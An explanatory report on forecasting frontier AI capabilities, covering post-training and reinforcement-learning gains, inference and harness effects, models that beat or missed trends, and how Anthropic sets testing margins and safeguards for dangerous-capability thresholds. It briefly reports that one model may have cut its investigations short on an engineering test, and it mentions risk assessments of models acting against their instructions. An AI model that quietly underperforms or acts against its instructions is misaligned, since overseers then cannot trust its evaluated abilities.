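Even a perfect forecast of the base model can be badly wrong about the finished product, because the developer keeps improving the model after pretraining. These improvements have often raised performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, and by far more on some tests. Researchers can now predict some of the gains from reinforcement learning, but mostly by extrapolating from a run that has already begun, and only to about twice the compute used so far.

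Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and agent software. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before answering, so its score depends on how much text people let it write. Tools such as a web browser or a programming environment let a model look things up and check its work. Agent software, often called a harness or scaffold, lets the model act in many steps by repeatedly passing its commands to the tools and returning the results.

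A developer often makes its pretraining forecast before it has decided on a model's post-training, reasoning time and tools, and it may change these again after release. It can also move compute from one training stage to another. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Anyone who had predicted GPT-5's capabilities by extending the trend in training compute would have overestimated the compute used.

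### Measuring the gains in compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a developer might train a model with compute C and then give it a web browser. If a model without the browser would need training compute C′ to reach the same score on a test, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the browser raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

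"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" used other researchers' published results to estimate how much post-training techniques improve performance. Most of the techniques it studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. The extra training usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table gives some examples.

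| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Computing cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Agent software that plans and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times higher |
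| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Training a model to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

These figures are old and rough, and many are only lower bounds. They also apply to particular tests, as the last row shows, so a gain of 20 doesn't make a model as good in general as one trained with 20 times the compute. Forecasters can't simply multiply the gains together, because Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much the techniques would achieve in combination. They also didn't know how the gains would change as models grew.

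Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same measure to models trained to reason before answering. The researchers fitted a curve relating compute to scores for a developer's ordinary models, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have with about nine times its pretraining compute. Across several pairs of models and three tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

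Comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly separates the effects of training and thinking time. These effects were about equal, so if the total gain was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about three. This assumes that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Epoch AI also had few models to compare, so the factor of 10 could easily be several times too high or too low.

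The gain varied a lot between tests, which is a bigger problem for forecasting. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. The researchers suspected that reasoning helps most when a computer can check the answers, but they found it hard to predict how much it would help on a specific test.

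### How much models with similar compute differ

A developer that can't predict its post-training exactly can at least look at how well other people's post-trained models have done with similar pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* did this for about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 newly tested ones, released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fail to beat.

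The gap between base models and this edge depended on the skill. Base models were already close to the edge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. A pretraining forecast therefore probably predicts what the finished model will know better than how well it will reason.

To test whether the edge was stable, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and measured what share of models from the next period, usually three months long, scored above it. If the edge had not moved, that share would be 2%. It stayed within two percentage points of 2% on the four tests where the edge held steady, but was higher on mathematics. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the earliest and latest dates in their data. That score rose from 3% to 94% on the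 hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may come from training small models on more text, because the estimate fixed the number of parameters but not the compute.

The stability on four tests helps a developer plan a model of familiar size. But the main stability test covered only amounts of compute already in the data, so it is weak evidence about a frontier model larger than any before it. The researchers also acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the edge. Reasoning training has already done something similar for mathematics, and a forecaster in early 2024 would have had little basis for including it.

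### Predicting the gains from reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining loss, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They described a model's score with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

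C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

In the largest experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the unstable first 1,500, and extended it to the rest. It predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the actual scores levelled off near 65%. They also predicted a larger model's progress from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law, which works for pretraining loss, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the 8-billion-parameter run. When the team left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling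 fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

This success was on a narrower task than forecasting before training. The team fitted the curve to the first half of the same run and extended it by a factor of two. OpenAI, by comparison, increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. The team also measured progress on held-out problems from the same collection the model trained on, so the test was similar to the training.

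A developer also needs to know its recipe before it can use such a curve. Three runs with the same recipe had ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, but different recipes had very different ceilings. For instance, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised one recipe's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised its final score. A short trial could therefore lead a developer to pick the worse recipe as well as predict the wrong score.

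Even with a fixed recipe, short runs may not determine the ceiling. Take a simplified version of the formula with a starting score of 20% and B = 1:

R(C) = 0.2 + (A − 0.2)/(1 + M/C)

The table compares two possible curves, with ceilings of 60% and 70%. Compute is in multiples of the smaller trial run.

| Compute, C | Score if A = 0.60 and M = 4 | Score if A = 0.70 and M = 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 27.6% |
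| 2 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 10 | 48.6% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 58.5% | 67.3% |

A developer with results only at C = 1 and C = 2 couldn't tell these curves apart. They differ by less than half a percentage point at those values, while a test of 1,000 questions with one attempt at each has a typical sampling error of about 1.4 points. Yet their forecasts for C = 100 are almost 9 points apart. Running the trial to C = 10 would help, because the curves differ by 3.5 points there, but it would take five times as much compute as stopping at C = 2.

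*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of ambiguity in real training runs. The researchers fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs: an S-curve, and a straight line in which the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. The formulas were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. When the team continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-curve predicted. The straight line must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100%, but the early results didn't show when.

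The predictions were reliable for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for individual programming and planning tests. Skills outside the training set could get worse. Performance on many other tasks moved in opposite directions for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma after both were trained on the same mathematics problems. This complicates safety forecasts, because a developer may not train on the dangerous skill it wants to predict.

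*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the link between pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess, where the team could train many small models with little compute and check every move. They pretrained models on human games, showed them worked examples, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, and the relationship grew tighter with more reinforcement learning. At the highest level of compute considered, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score (a correlation of 0.99, ignoring the sign). Models pretrained on more text also tended to improve faster.

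Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. Developers can therefore learn something about the finished model from a good loss forecast, provided they keep the rest of the recipe fixed. However, the study used small models and narrow subjects, and most of its runs were too short to determine a ceiling. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5%. A developer who tested the model only once or twice before reinforcement learning could easily have missed them.

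The method may not work for every task. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that not every reinforcement-learning environment has a scaling law. Meta, however, reports "smooth, predictable gains" for Muse Spark, including on tasks it hadn't used in training. Even if scores rise smoothly, the amount of reasoning may not. Meta also describes an abrupt change in how Muse Spark reasoned on some tests, where it at first improved by thinking longer. Because Meta penalised long thinking, the model then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later began to write more again.

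A developer could avoid some of these extrapolations by post-training its small trial models too. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tested something similar on released families of post-trained models, predicting the performance of the largest models from that of the smaller ones. The approach only works if the small models receive much the same post-training as the large one, and a developer may not have designed that training yet.

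### Reasoning time and agent software

A trained model's scores can vary widely depending on how much computing it is allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that success on hacking tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time it doubled the number of tokens a model could use per attempt.

AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, and estimated the longest tasks that models could complete with an 80% success rate. For the best current models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60%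 steeper at the larger budget. Forecasters who extrapolate from results at small budgets may therefore underestimate both current ability and the speed of progress.

More tokens don't always help; on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), used budgets ten to a thousand times larger than benchmarks normally allow. It also let models summarise their earlier work when they ran short of memory and submit up to 999 answers. A hacker who can keep trying may have similarly generous conditions.

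The evidence on agent software, or harnesses, is more mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to scores cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8's score ranged from 69.8% to 92.3% across four harnesses, while another model, GLM-5.1, varied by less than one percentage point.

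Other researchers found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reported differences of 0 to 8 points between harnesses for the same model, and only the largest was clearly distinguishable from chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that changing the harness typically changed the result on 13% of 45 hard tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Some harnesses helped particular models, but the advantage could reverse with a different model. The paper also cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

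Scores from competent harnesses probably differ by only a few points in most cases, with some large exceptions, but a badly connected harness can hide most of what a model can do. Forecasters can't reliably correct for the harness by measuring its effect on the previous model and adding that to the forecast for the next one.

### What to fix in advance

A forecast of a finished system should specify the model version, the reasoning budget (including the number of tokens and attempts), and the tools and agent software. It should also say how much effort testers will put into elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra tuning they use to bring out the model's abilities. A week of work by one engineer may give a very different result from two months by a team that can also fine-tune the model.

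If the developer hasn't settled these details, it can make separate forecasts for a few likely combinations. A forecast that leaves them open is almost impossible to score. For instance, a prediction that the best models will complete ten-hour hacking tasks would be five times too high at AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens and too low at its budget of 50 million. Developers may also invent new techniques after release, and a safety margin has to cover these because nobody can specify them in advance.

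## Checking finished models against expectation

Finished models have both exceeded and fallen short of expectations. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about five months ahead of the company's own trend in general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Behemoth reportedly disappointed their developers. Hardly any of these cases shows a failed forecast, because the developers published no forecasts to compare with the results.

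### What a model can fall short of

A result can differ from a forecast that the developer recorded, from the trend of its earlier models, from outsiders' guesses, or only from what the staff had hoped for. Suppose a developer's last three models scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a test. The developer uses trial runs to forecast 72% for the next model, outsiders guess 55%, and the model scores 70%. That score is 10 points above the trend and 15 above the outsiders' guess, but only 2 below the developer's forecast. If the developer keeps its forecast private, outsiders see a large, unexplained jump.

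Only a recorded forecast tests the developer's foresight. A trend line shows whether progress has kept its usual pace, and a company can deliberately break its own trend by spending more or finding a better method. The developer's hopes are the weakest baseline, since managers often set targets they don't expect to reach. Among frontier models, the clearest admitted miss against a recorded forecast so far is small. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest programming problems.

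### Mythos Preview and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic measured this leap with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score.

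The index relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, and puts both on one scale. In its usual form, the formula is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model would score 50%. The constant a sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A fitting program searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so the index can compare models from different years that share few benchmarks.

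The formula also shows why the newest models' capabilities are the hardest to estimate. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.2, models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50% and 88%. But a model at 170 would score 98.2% and one at 180 would score 99.8%, so the benchmark barely separates them. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection had become too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its capability estimate less certain than those of older models.

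Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with those Epoch AI publishes. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130 on the scale.

Anthropic plotted the scores of its successive best models against time to see whether the pace of improvement had changed. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change. Three different breakpoints gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

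That range is wide mainly because of how the ratio works. Take an invented trend of 14 points a year and a new model 6 points above it, a lead of about five months. If the later line simply runs from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new model, then

slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend)/(months since the breakpoint)

| Months since the breakpoint | Later slope, in points a year | Slope ratio |
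|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 28 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 23 | 1.6 |

Mythos Preview is equally far above the trend in every row. Anthropic's highest ratio, 4.3, came from a breakpoint at Opus 4.6, which it had released only two months before Mythos Preview. That ratio is poor evidence of a lasting fourfold speedup, because it comes from a line that covers two months and ends at one unusual model.

The distance from the old line is easier to interpret. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight best models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which puts it about five months ahead (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month ahead and within the normal error.

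The direction of the departure seems well established, but its exact size seems uncertain. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, and a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional. It calculates error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes those for Mythos Preview as "quite large". For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the 95% range ran from 158.2 to 169.0, a width equal to more than nine months of progress at the old pace.

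Scores also change when Anthropic adds new data and repeats the whole calculation. Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in July 2026 and 159.5 in September, though the model was the same. Anyone checking a forecast against this index would have to specify in advance which edition they were using.

### Whether Anthropic saw it coming

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a forecast for Mythos Preview from before its training. The system card mentions "early indications in the training" that the model would have very strong general capabilities. These worried the company enough that it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely, which it had not done for any previous model. Anthropic's expectations before the main run are unknown, so Mythos Preview departs from a trend but does not count as a failed prediction.

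The likely causes of the gains make it even harder to judge Anthropic's foresight. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI models had not given them much help. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the advances are secret. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, instead credits the larger size of Mythos Preview, since Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the line.

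Later results fit that explanation less well. The Opus models are a different class from the Mythos models, and Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend. But in July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model above that trend, with a score statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. If size were the whole explanation, Opus 5 should have stayed near the trend unless it was also much larger than earlier Opus models. Better training methods may have spread from one class to the other.

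Under either explanation, Anthropic probably knew the important facts before the main run. It knew how large the model would be, and it may have tried the new methods in small trial runs. A trend line based on past release dates includes neither the model's size nor the results of such trials. The company's private forecast could have been accurate even though its public trend line was five months behind, so the case is stronger evidence against trend lines than against developers' forecasts.

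### One jump or a faster pace

In April Anthropic did not know whether the steeper trend would continue. By September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had concluded that the jump was probably a one-time upward shift in the trend line, after which progress resumed at its old rate.

The scores are consistent with this. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, and in the September calculation the newer model scored 2.5 points higher. At the old pace, the score would have risen by about 3.1 points in that time. At 1.86 times that pace, the lowest slope ratio from April, it would have risen by about 5.8. But each score could easily be off by 4 points or more, so this comparison can't exclude a modest acceleration.

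Results on particular skills were less clear. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found that the model's results on a task of training a small language model quickly were "consistent with an above-trend increase" in some research skills. METR also thought Anthropic might have trained its models for similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on tests of open-ended research and conceptual argument. A general index can therefore stay on trend while one skill improves faster than the trend.

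METR (2026) then judged the next model, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above the 5.1 generation on tasks where a computer can verify success. METR was not paid and wrote the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit it and supplied some of the evidence. The assessment gives no predicted result, so it does not show whether the improvement was larger than expected.

Past trends may also become less reliable if AI speeds up AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate that AI assistance was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's own estimate in April was below 2. If the acceleration is real and continues, a trend line fitted to models developed with little such help would underestimate future progress.

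### The jump in hacking skills

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The skills followed from general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently. A model that understands programs well enough to repair them already has much of what it needs to find their weaknesses. A developer may predict only the skills it is training for, and so miss skills like these.

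For Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), researchers combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index of the same type as the ECI. Most of the tests measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw in software into a working attack. The researchers compared the models with the trend since early 2025:

| Model | Months ahead of trend in exploit development | 90% range |
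|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview is a lead of three months, so it was very probably ahead of the trend. The central estimate is larger than the five-month lead in Anthropic's general index, but the two estimates use different trends and both are uncertain, so they don't show that hacking improved more than other capabilities.

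Before this analysis, people had disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was any better than GPT-5.5. Some of them had tested an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Several of the available tests were also too easy to separate the two models. The gap became obvious on two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but these appeared only after the model was announced, so nobody outside Anthropic could have registered a forecast for them before training.

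The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview's main advantages may be fewer false alarms and more accurate ratings of how serious flaws are.

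ExploitBench is also a recent example of how all-or-nothing scoring can make progress look sudden. It divides exploit development into 16 milestones and covers 41 flaws. When encouraged to keep trying, Opus 4.8 reached 5.6 milestones on average and Opus 5 reached 10.1, not quite double. Across both test setups, Anthropic counted 2 complete exploits from Opus 4.8 and 99 from Opus 5. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks.

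Anthropic still considers such surprises possible. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its assessment of the risk that a model acts against its instructions.

OpenAI's Astra is another 2026 model that exceeded expectations. Its hacking skills reached "Critical", one level above the "High" that OpenAI had publicly planned for. This only loosely counts as a missed prediction, because planning for "High" did not rule out a higher level.

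### Orion and Behemoth

The best-known reports of models falling short of expectations rely mostly on anonymous sources. Orion was OpenAI's internal name for the model it released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The Information reported in November 2024 that employees who had tested Orion found that it improved on OpenAI's existing models by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported the same month that the model had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted and did poorly on programming questions unlike those in its training.

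Similar accounts from two news organisations are stronger evidence than one account, but both may have spoken to the same few people. Neither published an internal target, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model fell short of a forecast or only of what people had hoped for. OpenAI was still working on the model at the time, and later post-training may have changed it.

The modest test results of GPT-4.5 (Orion) after its release partly support the reports. But OpenAI's reasoning models had raised the standard for comparison during its development, so Orion might have looked more impressive a year earlier. If OpenAI staff were right that Orion's loss was predictable, loss forecasting worked, and the only disappointment was how little the lower loss improved the model's capabilities.

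Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. It said Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. A month later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some employees doubted that it was enough of an improvement over earlier versions to justify releasing it.

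These sources were also anonymous, but Meta's behaviour supports their account. The company had promoted Behemoth publicly and had an obvious interest in releasing it, but still had not done so when it introduced Muse Spark a year later. A developer may also hold back a model because it costs too much to run or because a better one is coming, so the missing release shows that something went wrong but not how far the model fell short. Meta had successfully predicted a Llama 3 benchmark score a year earlier, but that did not prevent this outcome. Whether it made a similar forecast for Behemoth is not public.

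A smaller disappointment from 2026 is much better documented. Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had yet measured on its general index, but its error on a task of predicting a series of numbers over time was 5.68, compared with 4.51 for Mythos 5 and 4.78 for the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers an error below 5.3 equivalent to 40 hours of skilled human work, so Opus 5 missed a threshold that its predecessor had met. Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 on a test of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

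In a similar case, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, Anthropic's test of diagnosing real problems from its past engineering work, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests the model may have cut its investigations short, in which case the low score would partly reflect how it spent its effort. Forecasters who rely on a general index will miss reversals like these, because gains on other tests offset them.

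### The record so far

In the table of cases, "strength of evidence" refers to the evidence that the result differed from the baseline in the second column, not that a forecast failed.

| Case | Baseline | Size of the miss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, easiest programming problems | Developer's recorded forecast | Lower than forecast, size unpublished | Fairly good: OpenAI reported it against its own interest |
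| Mythos Preview, general capability | Developer's past trend | 5.8 points higher, about 5 months | Good for direction, weak for exact size |
| Mythos Preview, exploit development | Trend in public test scores | About 7 months ahead (3 to 13) | Good |
| GPT-5.5, exploit development | Trend in public test scores | About 3 months ahead (1 to 5) | Fairly good |
| Mythos Preview, finding vulnerabilities | Earlier AI tools | Unclear | Weak, because spending rose too |
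| Opus 5, general capability | Trend up to Opus 4.6 | Higher, by about as much as Mythos models | Fairly good, but on an internal index |
| Astra, hacking risk | Developer's published planning assumption | One risk level higher | Good for the result, but the assumption was loose |
| Orion (GPT-4.5) | Staff hopes | Lower, size unknown | Moderate: anonymous reports and modest later results |
| Behemoth | Staff hopes and planned release | Lower, size unknown | Moderate: anonymous reports and no release |
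| Opus 5, predicting a series of numbers | Earlier models' results | Error 26% higher than Mythos 5's | Good, but only one narrow task |

Models that exceeded expectations are better measured than models that fell short, partly because companies test and advertise a successful model thoroughly. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview look remarkable, so Epoch AI's separate analysis is valuable, although it used some scores from Anthropic. When a model disappoints, the company has little reason to publish its scores, and outsiders have to rely on what people tell journalists.

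### The forecasts nobody hears about

Well-known surprises can't show how often developers are wrong, because people ignore results that match expectations. Suppose a developer records 40 forecasts, each with a range that should contain the result 90% of the time. If the 90% figure is right, about four results will still fall outside their ranges. People who hear only about those four may think the developer forecasts badly, even though its ranges were as reliable as it claimed.

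Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were where the old trend predicted, a kind of result that attracts little attention outside the field. The four Claude models above the old line (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) were not four separate surprises. After April, a forecaster could have moved the line up by 5.8 points and been roughly right about the later Mythos models. That forecast would have been too optimistic for Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so the hard part was knowing which line applied to which model.

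Anthropic's method also makes downward surprises hard to see. Its trend includes only models that set a new record, so a model that falls short of its predecessor doesn't lower the line and would show up only as a longer wait for the next record. Developers can also choose not to release a model, and Anthropic has said that it doesn't plan to release two of the models in its August risk report. Outsiders don't have the scores to tell whether those two are excellent or disappointing.

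Developers also keep accurate forecasts private for commercial reasons, since they gain little from proving that they forecast well. A published prediction with its fitted curve would show competitors how efficiently a company trains its models, and a published forecast that proved wrong would embarrass the company.

Anthropic recalculated the index for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. If most had, Mythos Preview would be much less remarkable. The company mentions this check but gives no results for individual models.

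## Setting safety margins when a forecast may be wrong

A developer that can't forecast when a dangerous skill will appear can still prepare for it. It can test its models regularly and start acting while they are still a safety margin below the capability threshold. It can also apply safeguards as soon as its tests no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has tried all of this since 2023, but stopped using a margin of fixed size after about a year. A rough calculation suggests that a developer testing every three months needs a margin of about eleven months of progress.

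### Testing at set increases in compute

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It also promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. Anthropic didn't know how much more scaling it would take to reach the next level, but after testing Claude 2 it saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify", so it committed to regular tests.

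It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer between its current model and the threshold. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw computing. If a developer doubles a model's compute and also finds a method that reaches the same performance with half the compute, effective compute rises fourfold.

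Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining on a mixture of material related to its thresholds, such as code and science. Like loss, this measure is an average, so it can miss a jump in one skill. It also missed most of the gains from post-training, which Anthropic counted in calendar months because it had no good measure of them.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. It also dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer".

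Informal forecasts partly replaced the buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to make "informal forecasts" of whether more training or better elicitation would raise a model's scores before the next full round. This meant estimating how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would do on the same tasks next time. Anthropic called both open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until people could rely on them for judgements about risk, which implies that they were not yet reliable enough. If a model was only just below a threshold, the official in charge could also allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the next test.

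### How much margin is enough

Suppose a developer measures its distance from a threshold in months of progress at the usual pace. A model that is eight months below the threshold will reach it in eight months if progress stays on trend. The developer tests every T months, and its forecast of where the model will be at the next test has an error with a standard deviation of σ months. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the margin M that keeps the chance of an unnoticed crossing at 5% is

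M = T + 1.645σ

With tests three months apart and an assumed σ of five months, M is 3 + 8.2, or about 11 months. The first three months cover the progress the developer expects between tests, and the rest covers the chance that it has misjudged the model or the pace of progress. The five-month figure is an assumption, but it is close to how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend.

| Months between tests | Standard deviation of forecast error, in months | Margin needed, in months |
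|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 9.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.2 |

Halving the time between tests shortens the margin by only a month and a half, while halving the forecast error shortens it by about four months. More frequent tests would probably also reduce the error slightly, because progress would have less time to depart from the trend. But they wouldn't help with a test whose results are wrong in the same way every time.

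Smaller margins are much riskier. With the original assumptions, a six-month margin leaves a 27% chance of an unnoticed crossing, and a three-month margin leaves a 50% chance.

Anthropic's abandoned buffer was close to the right size by this calculation. To explain what it means by a doubled rate of progress, the company uses a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, effective compute would take about ten months to grow sixfold, which was the size of the buffer. The chance of an unnoticed crossing would be about 9% with tests every three months and 22% with tests every six months.

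All of these figures are probably too optimistic for the most worrying skills. They are based on a normal distribution, which makes large surprises very rare, and if every earlier model has failed at a skill, there is no trend from which to measure the distance in months. The 5% chance also applies to only one threshold over one interval. If errors are independent, a developer exactly eleven months below each of four thresholds has a 19% chance of crossing at least one unnoticed.

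### Applying safeguards without proof

A developer that doesn't trust its estimate of how far a model is below a capability threshold can require evidence that the model is far enough below it. Under Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic first did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had this ability but could no longer rule it out, so it added classifiers (separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges) and stronger protection against theft of the model. More than nine months later, and after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the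 risk was high.

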